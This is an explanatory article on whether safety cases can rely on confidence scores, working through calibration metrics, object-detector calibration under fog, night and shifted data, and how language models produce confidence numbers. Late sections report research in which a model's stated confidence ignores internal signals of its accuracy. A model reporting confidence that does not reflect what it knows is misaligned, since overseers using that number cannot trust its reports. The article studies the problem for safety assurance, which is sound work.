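# Can safety cases rely on a language model's reported confidence? Lessons from object detector calibration

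## What does it mean to trust a confidence number, and what is a safety case?

Many machine-learning models attach a confidence score to their outputs, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the output is correct. An object detector, the kind of model that finds road users in a car's camera images, returns a list of detections. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) describes each detection as a box, a class label and a confidence score. One detection might be a box around a figure at the kerb, the label "pedestrian" and the score 0.9. A language model, which generates text, can state a similar number in words. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, it may answer "yes, 90% sure".

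Engineers like confidence numbers because they are available with the output, before anyone knows whether the output is right. A car could brake when its object detector reports a confidence of 0.9, and a company could let an AI system act alone when its confidence is high and call in a person when it is low. Someone will eventually have to argue that either system is safe, and it will then matter whether the argument can rely on the confidence number. Detectors are a useful comparison for language models because researchers have studied for years how detectors behave when the weather, the camera or the city changes.

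### Calibration and its measures

A score of 0.9 cannot be right or wrong about a single box. The figure at the kerb is a pedestrian or it is not, and both results are compatible with 0.9. The number becomes testable over a group: collect all the outputs with a score of 0.9 and count how many were correct. If about 90% were, and the match holds at 0.6, at 0.3 and at every other value, the confidence is calibrated. In symbols, let c be the confidence and let Y be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration requires

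Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the model uses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give this definition and trace it to statistical work on forecasters that is much older than deep learning.

Weather forecasting is the usual example. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that another calibrated forecaster could give 30% for one of those same days without contradiction, because each forecaster's number is an average over a different group of days. Similarly, a calibrated 0.9 for the figure at the kerb is the fraction of detections with that score that are correct, not the one true probability for that figure.

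Calibration is useful for planning. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a collision with a pedestrian as a loss of 1,000. An engineer who treats calibrated scores as real probabilities can calculate a braking rule's average loss in advance, and the estimate will match the average loss on the road, provided that the rule uses only the score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* gives the reason as a lemma. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, replacing every real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the score leaves the joint distribution of scores and outcomes unchanged.

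Real scores always miss this ideal by some margin, and the usual measure of the margin is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

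Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The ECE does not show whether the scores were too high or too low, because the formula drops the sign. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, a measure borrowed from psychology that subtracts accuracy from mean confidence over the whole set. For the 200 answers, that is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. This equals the ECE only because all the error is in one direction. If 70 of the lower hundred had been right instead of 60, the ECE would be 0.10 but overconfidence would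 be zero, because the excess confidence in the upper hundred would cancel the underconfidence in the lower hundred.

The ECE also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or hold equal numbers of outputs, can change which of two methods looks better. Small samples also add bias. If a perfectly calibrated source gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, exactly nine will be right only about 39% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap of at least 0.1. The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in different bins do not cancel. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the binning method.

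The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the mean of (c − Y)² over all outputs, and lower is better. In the example, a right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, while at 0.6 the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The mean is 0.205. Statisticians call the score strictly proper because a forecaster minimises its expected value only by giving the true probability. Lin and colleagues also describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's way of splitting the score into three terms. The reliability term measures miscalibration. The resolution term, which lowers the score, measures how much accuracy differs between groups. The third term depends only on the overall share of right answers. For the 200 answers, the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205.

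### Calibration without discrimination

A model that succeeds at 35% of its jobs and always reports 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence can't help a supervisor who has time to check only some of the jobs choose which ones, because it is the same for jobs that will succeed and jobs that will fail.

The model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 35% model scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

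Confidence scores can also rank answers perfectly while being poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with one right answer and one wrong answer. If the right answer has the higher confidence, the ranking is perfect, however inflated both numbers are. The table below applies three scoring schemes to the same 200 answers, 140 of them right. The values follow from the definitions, with ten equal-width bins for the ECE.

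| Confidence assigned | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to one hundred answers (80 right), 0.6 to the rest (60 right) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 to every right answer, 0.95 to every wrong one | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.271 | 1.00 |

The constant 0.7 has the best ECE, although it carries no information about any particular answer. The two-level scheme has a slightly better Brier score than the others, because the Brier score also reflects the difference between the groups. The scheme with the worst ECE and Brier score is the only one that would let a supervisor catch every error, by rejecting all answers below a threshold such as 0.97.

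How much this matters depends on how people use the number. They need calibration to estimate how often a system fails, and discrimination to decide which outputs to hold back. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) stress in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that filtering with a score that discriminates poorly discards right answers, a loss they call a "utility tax". In the two-level scheme, accepting only the answers at 0.9 lowers the share of wrong answers from 30% to 20% but also discards 60 of the 140 right ones.

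Rare failures widen the gap between the two properties, and safety work is mostly about rare failures. If a system goes wrong in 2% of cases, a constant confidence of 0.98 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.02. These scores look excellent, but the constant confidence identifies none of the failures. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) makes this point about probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. When the event to predict is uncommon, a probe that always outputs the base rate is calibrated but "useless for gating".

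### Dataset shift

All of these measures describe a model on a particular set of inputs. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* defines calibration relative to a given distribution of cases. Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to fit a model or its calibration and the data the model receives in use.

Fog is the standard example from driving. A team trains a detector and checks its scores using only images from clear days. Fog then lowers the contrast, which changes the pixels but not the correct labels, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. The team has not measured how often a score of 0.9 is right in fog. Deshmukh and colleagues class this as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For a language model, the change may be a new type of task. Michael and colleagues' collection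 of question sets includes logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and true-or-false trivia. A developer who had checked a model's confidence only on the trivia would have no grounds for assuming that 90% means the same thing on the puzzles.

Shift can also come from a change in the mix of cases, with no change in how anything looks. Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of one city having more pedestrians than another. Suppose that half the boxes a detector labels "pedestrian" contain pedestrians and half contain lookalikes such as posters and mannequins, and that the scores are calibrated on this mix. A score of 0.9 must then be nine times as common among pedestrians as among lookalikes. If the car moves to a shopping street where lookalikes outnumber pedestrians nine to one, the two ratios cancel, and a box with a score of 0.9 contains a pedestrian only half the time.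 The AUROC, which measures ranking, stays the same because it depends only on how scores are spread within each group. The scores are no longer calibrated, but nothing in the detector's output has changed to reveal it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision such as a launch, then a reviewer examines it before the decision-makers read it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) place the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument for its safety is convincing.

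Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill many people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues recount that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules, and that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach. A company could follow every rule without examining how its own plant might fail. A safety case requires that examination because the company must show that the risk is acceptable, which compliance with a standard does not establish by itself. The method has since spread to aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety.

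A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept. The evidence includes test results, inspections and expert reports. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough to support the claim. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. Its top-level claim is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes evaluations of those abilities and reports from outside testers who tried to get the model to show them. The sketch also sets the case's scope, which covers who can use the model, through what interface and with which safeguards, and how much the model can improve before the developer has to write a new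 case.

Large claims are usually divided into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its assessment of misalignment, roughly the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, into eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, which is supported by four sub-claims about earlier models, training methods and test results.

The argument is the easiest element to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases that places evidence directly under a claim about cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. They also warn of "paper safety", which means producing documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, though most practitioners consider them effective.

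Frontier AI developers have adopted safety cases because their models change too fast for a fixed list of tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet say in detail which evaluations or safeguards future systems will need, and asks developers for a strong argument for safety instead. The stakes of single decisions have also grown, so Google DeepMind (2025) reviews safety cases before it releases models that reach certain dangerous capability levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal for the documentation that should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

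A calibration result holds only for the distribution of inputs it was measured on, and a safety case holds only for the setting named in its scope. A developer who wants to use a confidence number in a safety case, whether to trigger a human check or to support a claim about error rates, therefore has to argue that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in that setting. For the pedestrian detector, a calibration test on clear-day images is not enough if the scope includes fog.

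## What happens to an object detector's confidence when conditions change?

Fog affects a detector's confidence score indirectly, by changing the image that the detector processes in several steps to produce the score. Changed conditions can leave the score too high, or they can cause the detector to output no box for an object, and therefore no score.

### How a detection gets its score

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in two stages. One neural network proposes regions of the image that may contain an object. A second network adjusts the box around each region and assigns a probability to each object class and to "background", which means no object. These probabilities sum to 1. If "pedestrian" receives 0.9, that is the confidence score for the pedestrian detection.

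A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for one pedestrian. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) describes an implementation in which the detector starts from 1,000 candidate boxes and discards those with a probability below a set threshold. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score and deleting others that overlap it heavily. DETR instead outputs exactly 100 boxes per image and is trained not to produce duplicates. The YOLO family scores boxes across the whole image in a single pass, without a separate proposal stage.

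Most of the boxes left after duplicate removal are low-confidence guesses. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that a detector called ATSS still produced 86.4 boxes per image at this stage on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with an average of 7.3 labelled objects per image. Engineers therefore set a final confidence threshold, and the car acts only on boxes that score above it. The threshold with the lowest overall error was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so a box with a score of 0.5 would be kept with ATSS but discarded with Faster R-CNN.

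### Adapting the calibration error to boxes

The ECE needs a measure of accuracy. A language model that answers 200 questions gives an examiner 200 answers to mark. A detector has no such list. Its right answers would have to include every place where it correctly reported nothing, and Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, note that an image contains an arbitrary number of these "non-objects". Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, therefore replaced accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. In its simplest form, their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is

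D-ECE = Σ (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |precision in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A box counts as correct if it has the right label and fits the object closely enough. Evaluations usually measure fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the reported and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Many accept a box at an IoU of 0.5, but that cut-off is a convention. Küppers and colleagues evaluated the same Faster R-CNN scores at two cut-offs and found a D-ECE of 19.2% at 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75. The error rose because the stricter cut-off counted fewer boxes as correct while the scores stayed the same.

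The convention allows less placement error for small objects. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied people in infrared drone images, where a person can be 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector places a box of that size two pixels too far to the side and one too high, the IoU is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. The same displacement of a 32-by-96-pixel box gives an IoU of 0.87.

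Oksuz and colleagues argue that the score should reflect the fit as well as the label. Their localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) compares confidence with the product of the two:

LaECE = Σ (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |precision in bin × mean IoU of the correct boxes − mean confidence in bin|

The localisation-aware error (LaECE) is the average of the errors for each object class. If 100 boxes have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct with a mean IoU of 0.75, the D-ECE is zero. The LaECE is 20%, because it compares the score of 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.75, which is 0.6. To remove that error, a developer would lower the scores to 0.6, although 80% of the boxes are correct. A score with a LaECE of zero is therefore not the probability that the box is correct, and an engineer has to know which of the two definitions a calibration claim uses. 3D detectors need another variant. *Query2Uncertainty*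 (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measures fit by the distance between box centres. A perfect match gets full credit, an error of one metre gets half, and an error of two metres gets none.

Boxes with very low scores can distort both measures. If ten boxes have an average gap of 20% and the detector adds ninety boxes that score zero and match nothing, the error drops to 2%, because zero is a perfectly calibrated score for a box that matches nothing. Oksuz and colleagues tested this with one-pixel dummy boxes. As they added more, the calibration error fell, while average precision, the usual benchmark measure of detection accuracy, did not change. They recommend measuring calibration only on boxes that pass the final threshold. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues later found that the common practice of reporting D-ECE alongside average precision leads to incorrect conclusions.

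### Box size and position

A single calibration figure also averages over very different boxes. Küppers and colleagues mapped the calibration error of a detector called R-FCN across the image and found that it grew towards the edges. This matters in traffic because a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears at the edge of the frame. The error also varied with the width and height of the box.

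These differences can remain after a correction that looks successful. For a detector called SSD, a standard correction based only on the score reduced the D-ECE to 1.3%. But when Küppers and colleagues grouped the boxes by width and height as well as score, the error was 11.4% before the correction and 10.7% after it. A correction that also used the size of the box reduced this error to 4.7%.

A detector can look calibrated in one setting and not in another because errors in opposite directions cancel only for certain mixes of objects. Suppose detections scored 0.6 are correct 40% of the time for small boxes and 80% of the time for large ones. With equal numbers of each, 60% are correct, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If the car moves to open country, where nine out of ten of these detections are of small, distant objects, only 44% are correct.

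Gilg and colleagues proved that this kind of bias also makes a detector worse at ranking its boxes. A detector reaches its highest expected average precision when it ranks boxes by their true chance of being correct. It can't do this if boxes with equal scores have different chances of being correct. The loss seems small in practice. When they corrected the CenterNet detector's scores separately for three size groups, preserving the order within each group, its average precision rose from 40.1 to 40.4.

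### Corrupted images

Oksuz and colleagues built the most detailed test of detector confidence under changed conditions. It covers two uses, everyday photographs and driving, with 155,000 distinct test images for each. Of these, 45,000 show the kinds of object the detectors trained on but come from a different dataset. The everyday detectors, for example, trained on COCO and were tested on images from Objects365. The researchers also made three corrupted copies of each of these 45,000 images, at mild, medium and severe strength, choosing at random from 15 types of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. The other 110,000 images contain none of the kinds of object from training.

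They also converted standard detectors into what they call self-aware detectors, which can reject a whole image instead of reporting boxes, so that a person can handle difficult scenes. These detectors discard boxes that score below a threshold chosen for each class, and they correct the scores using a straight-line fit to labelled validation images.

To measure how well the detectors did their job, Oksuz and colleagues used a combined detection error that counts false boxes, missed objects and poor fit:

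error = (false boxes + missed objects + total misfit of the correct boxes) ÷ (false boxes + missed objects + correct boxes)

The misfit of a correct box is 0 for a perfect fit and rises toward 1 as the box's IoU falls to the minimum required to count as correct. The table gives the results in percent.

| Self-aware detector | LaECE, uncorrupted | LaECE, corrupted | Detection error, uncorrupted | Detection error, corrupted |
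|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday | 17.3 | 18.1 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday | 16.4 | 17.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 9.5 | 7.2 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ATSS, driving | 8.8 | 6.8 | 71.5 | 81.5 |

Corruption raised the detection error by about ten points in every row. The calibration error rose by at most 1.5 points in the everyday case and fell in the driving case. Judged by calibration error alone, the driving detectors would have seemed slightly more trustworthy under corruption.

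The score correction does not explain this stability. Without it, the everyday Faster R-CNN had a much larger calibration error, but corruption still raised that error only from 41.7% to 43.9%. These figures may make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, since the detectors could reject severely corrupted images without penalty. Changing the dataset reduced performance more than corruption did. The same Faster R-CNN had a detection error of 59.5% on validation images from the collection used for training and 74.9% on the uncorrupted test images.

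Detection error can rise while the D-ECE stays at zero. For example, a detector reports eight boxes in a street scene containing ten objects, all with a score of 0.75. Six boxes are correct, with an average misfit of 0.5. That leaves two false boxes and four missed objects, so the detection error is (2 + 4 + 3) ÷ 12, or 75%. In fog, the detector reports only four boxes, again with a score of 0.75, and three are correct with the same average misfit. With one false box and seven missed objects, the error is (1 + 7 + 1.5) ÷ 11, or 86%. Precision is 75% in both cases, which matches the scores, so the D-ECE is zero.

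### Harder tasks and unfamiliar objects

A detector's calibration can change when conditions change. Huseljic and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and DETR on two sets of COCO classes, one with only giraffes and elephants and the other with ten kinds of traffic object. They then tested the detectors on images of the same classes from another collection, Open Images. Their calibration measure covers the probabilities of all classes, including background, and lower values mean better calibration.

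On the traffic images, both detectors got worse after the switch. DETR's average precision fell from 0.488 to 0.381 and its calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.099, while Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.085 to 0.150. On the animal images, both detectors improved. DETR's average precision rose from 0.701 to 0.718 and its calibration error fell from 0.053 to 0.046. Huseljic and colleagues attribute this to easier images, since the animals in the new dataset were about 50% larger and there were fewer in each image. Two pairs of datasets are not much evidence for a general rule, but they do show that a shift in the input doesn't always worsen calibration, so an engineer who knows only that the input has changed cannot tell whether calibration has improved or worsened.

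The decline in reliability did not show in the detectors' scores either. For the traffic classes, Huseljic and colleagues saw no noticeable change after the switch in how evenly the detectors spread their probabilities over the classes, a common measure of uncertainty.

Duplicate removal also affected calibration. On the original traffic images, Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.030 to 0.085 after duplicate removal and the detector's other filters. With the animal classes, the same processing turned underconfident object scores into overconfident ones. One likely reason is that ten boxes around the same giraffe count as ten correct detections before duplicate removal and as one afterwards, while isolated false boxes remain. A calibration result for the neural network alone may therefore not apply to the full detector installed in a car.

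Objects outside the training classes are a separate problem. Huseljic and colleagues showed the detectors images containing none of COCO's 80 classes, and the detectors assigned high probability to "background". Their example is a flock of sheep on the road in front of a car whose detector was trained only on traffic objects. The car cannot distinguish the sheep from an empty road using the detector's output.

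At first sight, Oksuz and colleagues found the opposite. Their detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well when the researchers averaged the uncertainty (1 minus the score) of the three highest-scoring boxes and rejected images whose average was too high. They measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. For the everyday detectors, it was between 0.84 and 0.86 on the most similar unfamiliar images, which came from the same collection as the familiar ones, and above 0.99 on photographs of house numbers. The researchers attribute these results to training, which can include about a thousand times as many regions without an object as with one and so teaches the classifier not to give high scores to everything.

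The results are compatible because the familiar images showed objects from the training classes and the unfamiliar images showed none, so an absence of confident boxes was enough to tell them apart. The researchers tuned the rejection threshold on validation photographs in which they had blanked out the labelled objects. This rule would probably also reject an empty road. It would accept a road with three clearly visible cars and a sheep, because the cars produce three confident boxes.

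### Missed objects

The calibration metrics D-ECE and LaECE average over the boxes a detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses does not affect them. Küppers and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced D-ECE. A missed object has no score, so someone who sees only a detector's output cannot calibrate the detector against recall, the share of real objects it finds.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog did little harm, but average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, found 45% of the people in the clear daytime images and 25% of those in the night images. Yet its calibration error fell slightly, from 1.6% to 1.4%. The boxes it labelled as people were correct 69% of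 the time in clear daytime images and 73% of the time at night.

The small fall in calibration error may be noise. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that reliably detecting even a 2% error takes about 10,000 samples. If the evaluation included faint boxes, they may also have helped keep the error low. The day and night images came from different collections, so the camera and the location changed along with the light. Even so, the calibration error stayed near 1.5% while the detector went from missing about half of the people to missing three quarters.

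Other detectors in the same test had higher calibration error at night, rising from 20% to 26% for Faster R-CNN and from 44% to 58% for DETR. A developer with labelled night images would notice a rise like this but would get no warning from YOLO's flat error. Mahin and colleagues interpret that flat error as steady agreement between confidence and correctness in poor visibility.

The problem also occurs in conditions other than darkness. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites another result for the driving version of Faster R-CNN that Oksuz and colleagues tested. At its chosen threshold, 13% of the detector's boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects, even though a box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as a match.

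Researchers can include missed objects in the calibration error if they have labelled images. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes measures that count each missed object as a detection with a confidence of zero. Huseljic and colleagues count it as a prediction of "background" with a probability of 1. Either way, a miss becomes a confident mistake and raises the error. But these measures work only in testing, where somebody has marked the true objects. Taylor and colleagues point out that on the road, the detector leaves no record of a miss.

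Taylor and colleagues therefore set the threshold by the share of missed objects instead of by the meaning of the score. Their method, conformal risk control, takes n labelled images and finds the highest threshold that satisfies

n ÷ (n + 1) × (average share of objects missed) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

With 100 labelled images, the average share missed must be at most 19.2%. The small margin below 20% compensates for the limited sample. The expected share missed on new images is then at most 20%, as long as they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

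Night images don't meet that condition. With a threshold set on clear days to limit misses to 20%, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images restored the 20% limit, but they had to be so low that the detector raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Lowering the threshold also helps only with objects that already have a low-confidence candidate box. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that if the detector never generated a candidate box for a pedestrian, no improvement to the later stages can recover the detection.

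## Where does a language model's confidence number come from?

A detector calculates a score for each box as it produces the box. A language model produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and has no built-in score for whether an answer is right. Developers have to get a confidence score some other way, and the usual methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

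### Ways to obtain a number

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that the model answers Canberra.

One method uses the probabilities from which the model picks its tokens. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If the prompt offers the options (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney and (C) Melbourne, a developer can keep the logits of the three letters, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and apply the softmax to those three alone:

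P(A) = exp(z_A ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z_A ÷ T) + exp(z_B ÷ T) + exp(z_C ÷ T)]

Here z is the logit of each letter and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. With logits of 3, 2 and 0, option A gets a probability of 0.71. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so at T = 2.5 the same logits give A 0.51.

Faster R-CNN scores its boxes in much the same way, but its list of classes includes "background". The three answer letters include no equivalent, and their probabilities sum to 1 even if every option is wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely.

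Without a list of options, the token probabilities measure how likely the model is to use a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose the model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with 0.3 and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with 0.15. All three make the same claim, which has a total probability of 0.95, but the full sentence has only 0.15. Length lowers the probability further, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, note that it is sometimes feasible to add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but that a complex claim has too many of them.

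Kadavath and colleagues used a second query to get a probability for the claim itself, however the answer is worded. They showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of A, which they call P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but it was reasonably calibrated with 20 examples.

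A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This verbalized confidence requires only the model's text, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. But the model generates "85%" as it generates any other text, and may give a different number if asked again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked for a confidence rating on the same question several times. For Claude, the standard deviation of the repeated ratings averaged 0.02 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 0.13 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

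The last method is to ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, drew 100 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model judge how many meant the same as the answer the model gave at temperature 0. If the model answers "Canberra" at temperature 0 when asked for the capital of Australia, and 83 of the 100 answers match, the confidence is 0.83. A wrong answer also gets high confidence if the model gives it consistently, so a model that has learned a misconception and answers "Sydney" 98 times out of 100 gets 0.98.

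| Method | Access needed | What the number measures directly |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, lettered options | Token probabilities | How likely the model is to choose that letter from the list |
| Token probability, free text | Token probabilities | How likely the model is to produce that exact wording |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a second query | How likely the model is to label the answer "true" |
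| Verbalized confidence | Text only | Nothing by construction; the text presents it as the chance of being right |
| Agreement among samples | Text of many answers and a way to match their meanings | How likely the model is to give the same answer again |

The right-hand column describes the model's behaviour in every row. A developer has to test whether any of these numbers matches the share of correct answers.

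### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models and found that the probabilities of lettered options were well calibrated and that calibration improved with model size. In a short side experiment, assistants trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that this commercial model's token probabilities were also less well calibrated after post-training than before.

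Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would reduce the model's prediction error on its training text, and training tends to find such improvements if they are easy to learn. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct the probabilities in this way. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and only right answers are rewarded, the model maximises its expected reward by giving that answer every time, so its samples all agree even though they are right only 70% of the time.

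Nakkiran and colleagues ran experiments that fit this account. They measured how often a model's sampled answers agreed, using four sets of questions and both base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. The researchers think step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration because the model cannot predict, before it starts to reason, which answer it will reach.

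Fine-tuning does not always damage calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning and found that it improved more often than it worsened. When fine-tuning does damage calibration, much of the damage seems to be in the scale of the numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to raise the temperature to 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's option probabilities on factual questions. The ECE was then 0.046 and the AUROC 0.90. The original probabilities had therefore been far too extreme, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones well.

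Verbalized confidence has a separate origin, because pretraining does little to teach a model to state accurate percentages about itself. Lin, Hilton and Evans were the first to train a model to do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. On new problems with several correct answers, the stated numbers had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, scoring 0.104. The stated numbers scored 0.155, slightly worse than the 0.153 from a constant guess.

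### What the stated number tracks inside the model

When a model reports 95% confidence, that number might depend on something inside the model that distinguishes questions it will get right from questions it will get wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict a chosen quantity. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space.

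They first gave the models problems to solve, without mentioning confidence, and fitted a probe to predict how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. In Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They then asked the models only to rate their chance of solving the problem, and fitted a second probe to predict the stated number. Both probes worked on new questions, but their directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

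Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed for a good confidence statement but does not use it when stating its confidence. The angle between the probes is weak evidence for this on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and the outputs of perpendicular probes can still rise and fall together if the activations they read are correlated. The researchers also fitted the accuracy probe to the correct answers, an advantage the model did not have.

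When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 for the rating-only prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution therefore appears to be enough to cause the effect.

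They also found that adding the confidence direction to Llama's activations raised its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, while subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. When they adjusted Mistral's activations for each question so that its stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate, its ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033. They had already calibrated the probe on labelled questions, so this shows that researchers can make a model state the probe's number, but not that the model would arrive at that number by itself.

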